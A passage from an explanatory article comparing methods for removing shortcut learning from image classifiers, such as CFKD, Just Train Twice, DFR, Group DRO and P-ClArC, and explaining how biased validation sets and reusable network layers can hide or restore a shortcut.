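| CFKD | None | Not required | Judge altered images |

CFKD is the only one of these methods that can start before anyone has identified the shortcut. Just Train Twice comes close, but Liu and colleagues needed group labels to choose its settings. Once a developer knows the shortcut, labelling photographs can be less work than using CFKD, because each photograph needs only one label, while a human teacher in CFKD might have to judge four altered versions of it.

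DFR and Group DRO both needed less computation than CFKD. DFR usually finished within a few passes through the data. Group DRO needed hundreds of passes, sometimes more than a thousand, but never took over two hours on these small datasets.

Penalizing a model for using a known shortcut may not be enough if other features are correlated with it. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tested such penalties on artificial data and found that they worked much less well when the shortcut was strongly correlated with concepts the developer hadn't named. For example, a model could stop using the postcode and rely on an unlisted feature that carries the same information.

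An explanation can also show the developer what a model is relying on, which a change in accuracy doesn't. Just Train Twice collects the examples a model gets wrong, and nobody has to find out what they have in common. The altered follicle images, by contrast, showed the researchers that the network was judging size.

The methods all aim for equal or better accuracy in groups defined by label and shortcut, and none is designed to close a demographic parity gap. If 60 per cent of one group of borrowers repay and 40 per cent of another, a lender using a model that predicts repayment perfectly will have 100 per cent accuracy in every group but still approve the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. A developer who wants to reduce that gap has to measure and correct it separately.

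### Checking that the bias is gone

Developers normally set aside part of their data as a validation set and keep whichever version of a model does best on it. If they split the data at random, the validation set contains the same spurious correlation as the training set, so they can end up keeping a biased version.

Suppose the watermark matches the mouth in 196 of 200 validation photographs. A network that uses only the watermark scores 98 per cent, while one that uses only the mouth scores, say, 94 per cent. The developer therefore keeps the watermark network, although it would score 50 per cent on photographs with equal numbers from each group. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected network for the two-sided tissue data had this problem, with 99.0 per cent accuracy in validation and 55.3 per cent on a balanced test set.

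The same problem can undo a correction, because most methods have settings to choose. Liu and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice in two ways. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 62.5 | 86.7 |
| Hair | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Choosing a model by worst-group accuracy requires a validation set with group labels and enough examples of each group. To define the groups, someone has to suspect the shortcut already. On the bird data, Just Train Twice did as well with 119 validation images as with ten times as many, but its accuracy fell to 76.0 per cent when Liu and colleagues cut the 119 images by half.

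Delzer and Bender's two-sided data has only two validation images in each of two rare groups, so chance strongly affects the validation results for those groups. A network that classifies 30 per cent of rare cases correctly has a 0.8 per cent chance of getting all four images right. If a developer tries 100 settings that all produce such networks, and their results are independent, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one network gets all four right. A much better network that classifies 80 per cent of rare cases correctly has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one image wrong.

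Delzer and Bender found many signs that validation results were a poor guide to test results. On the one-sided hair data, P-ClArC did best in validation when they applied it at the first layer, but best on test data when they applied it at the sixth. On the follicles, the version of P-ClArC they selected scored 76.6 per cent, while one that differed only in how they estimated the shortcut's direction would have scored 81.1. On the follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing a version of RR-ClArC by validation accuracy worked no better than choosing at random. They suspect that Group DRO gave steadier results partly because it has fewer settings to try, so a biased network has fewer chances to pass validation by luck.

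CFKD's feedback accuracy needs no group labels, but it can't reveal a bias that the teacher shares. A developer can check for bias more directly by changing only the shortcut in each test image and seeing whether the output changes. This works well for a watermark but less well for gender, which is hard to change in isolation. A developer can also collect test data in which the correlation doesn't hold, such as images from a hospital with different equipment. Vitry and colleagues suggest relabelled data from actual use or purpose-built stress tests.

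A model can pass such a test and still hold the information that made it biased. Deng and colleagues took a Group DRO network with 86.3 per cent worst-group accuracy on hair colour, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7 per cent, close to the 40.0 per cent of an uncorrected network. With their penalty on differences between the network's internal states for men and women, it fell only to 64.1 per cent. They caution that this doesn't show that the Group DRO network uses gender, since its original last layer may ignore it. But companies often reuse a network's early layers for new tasks, and a new last layer trained on biased data could bring the shortcut back.
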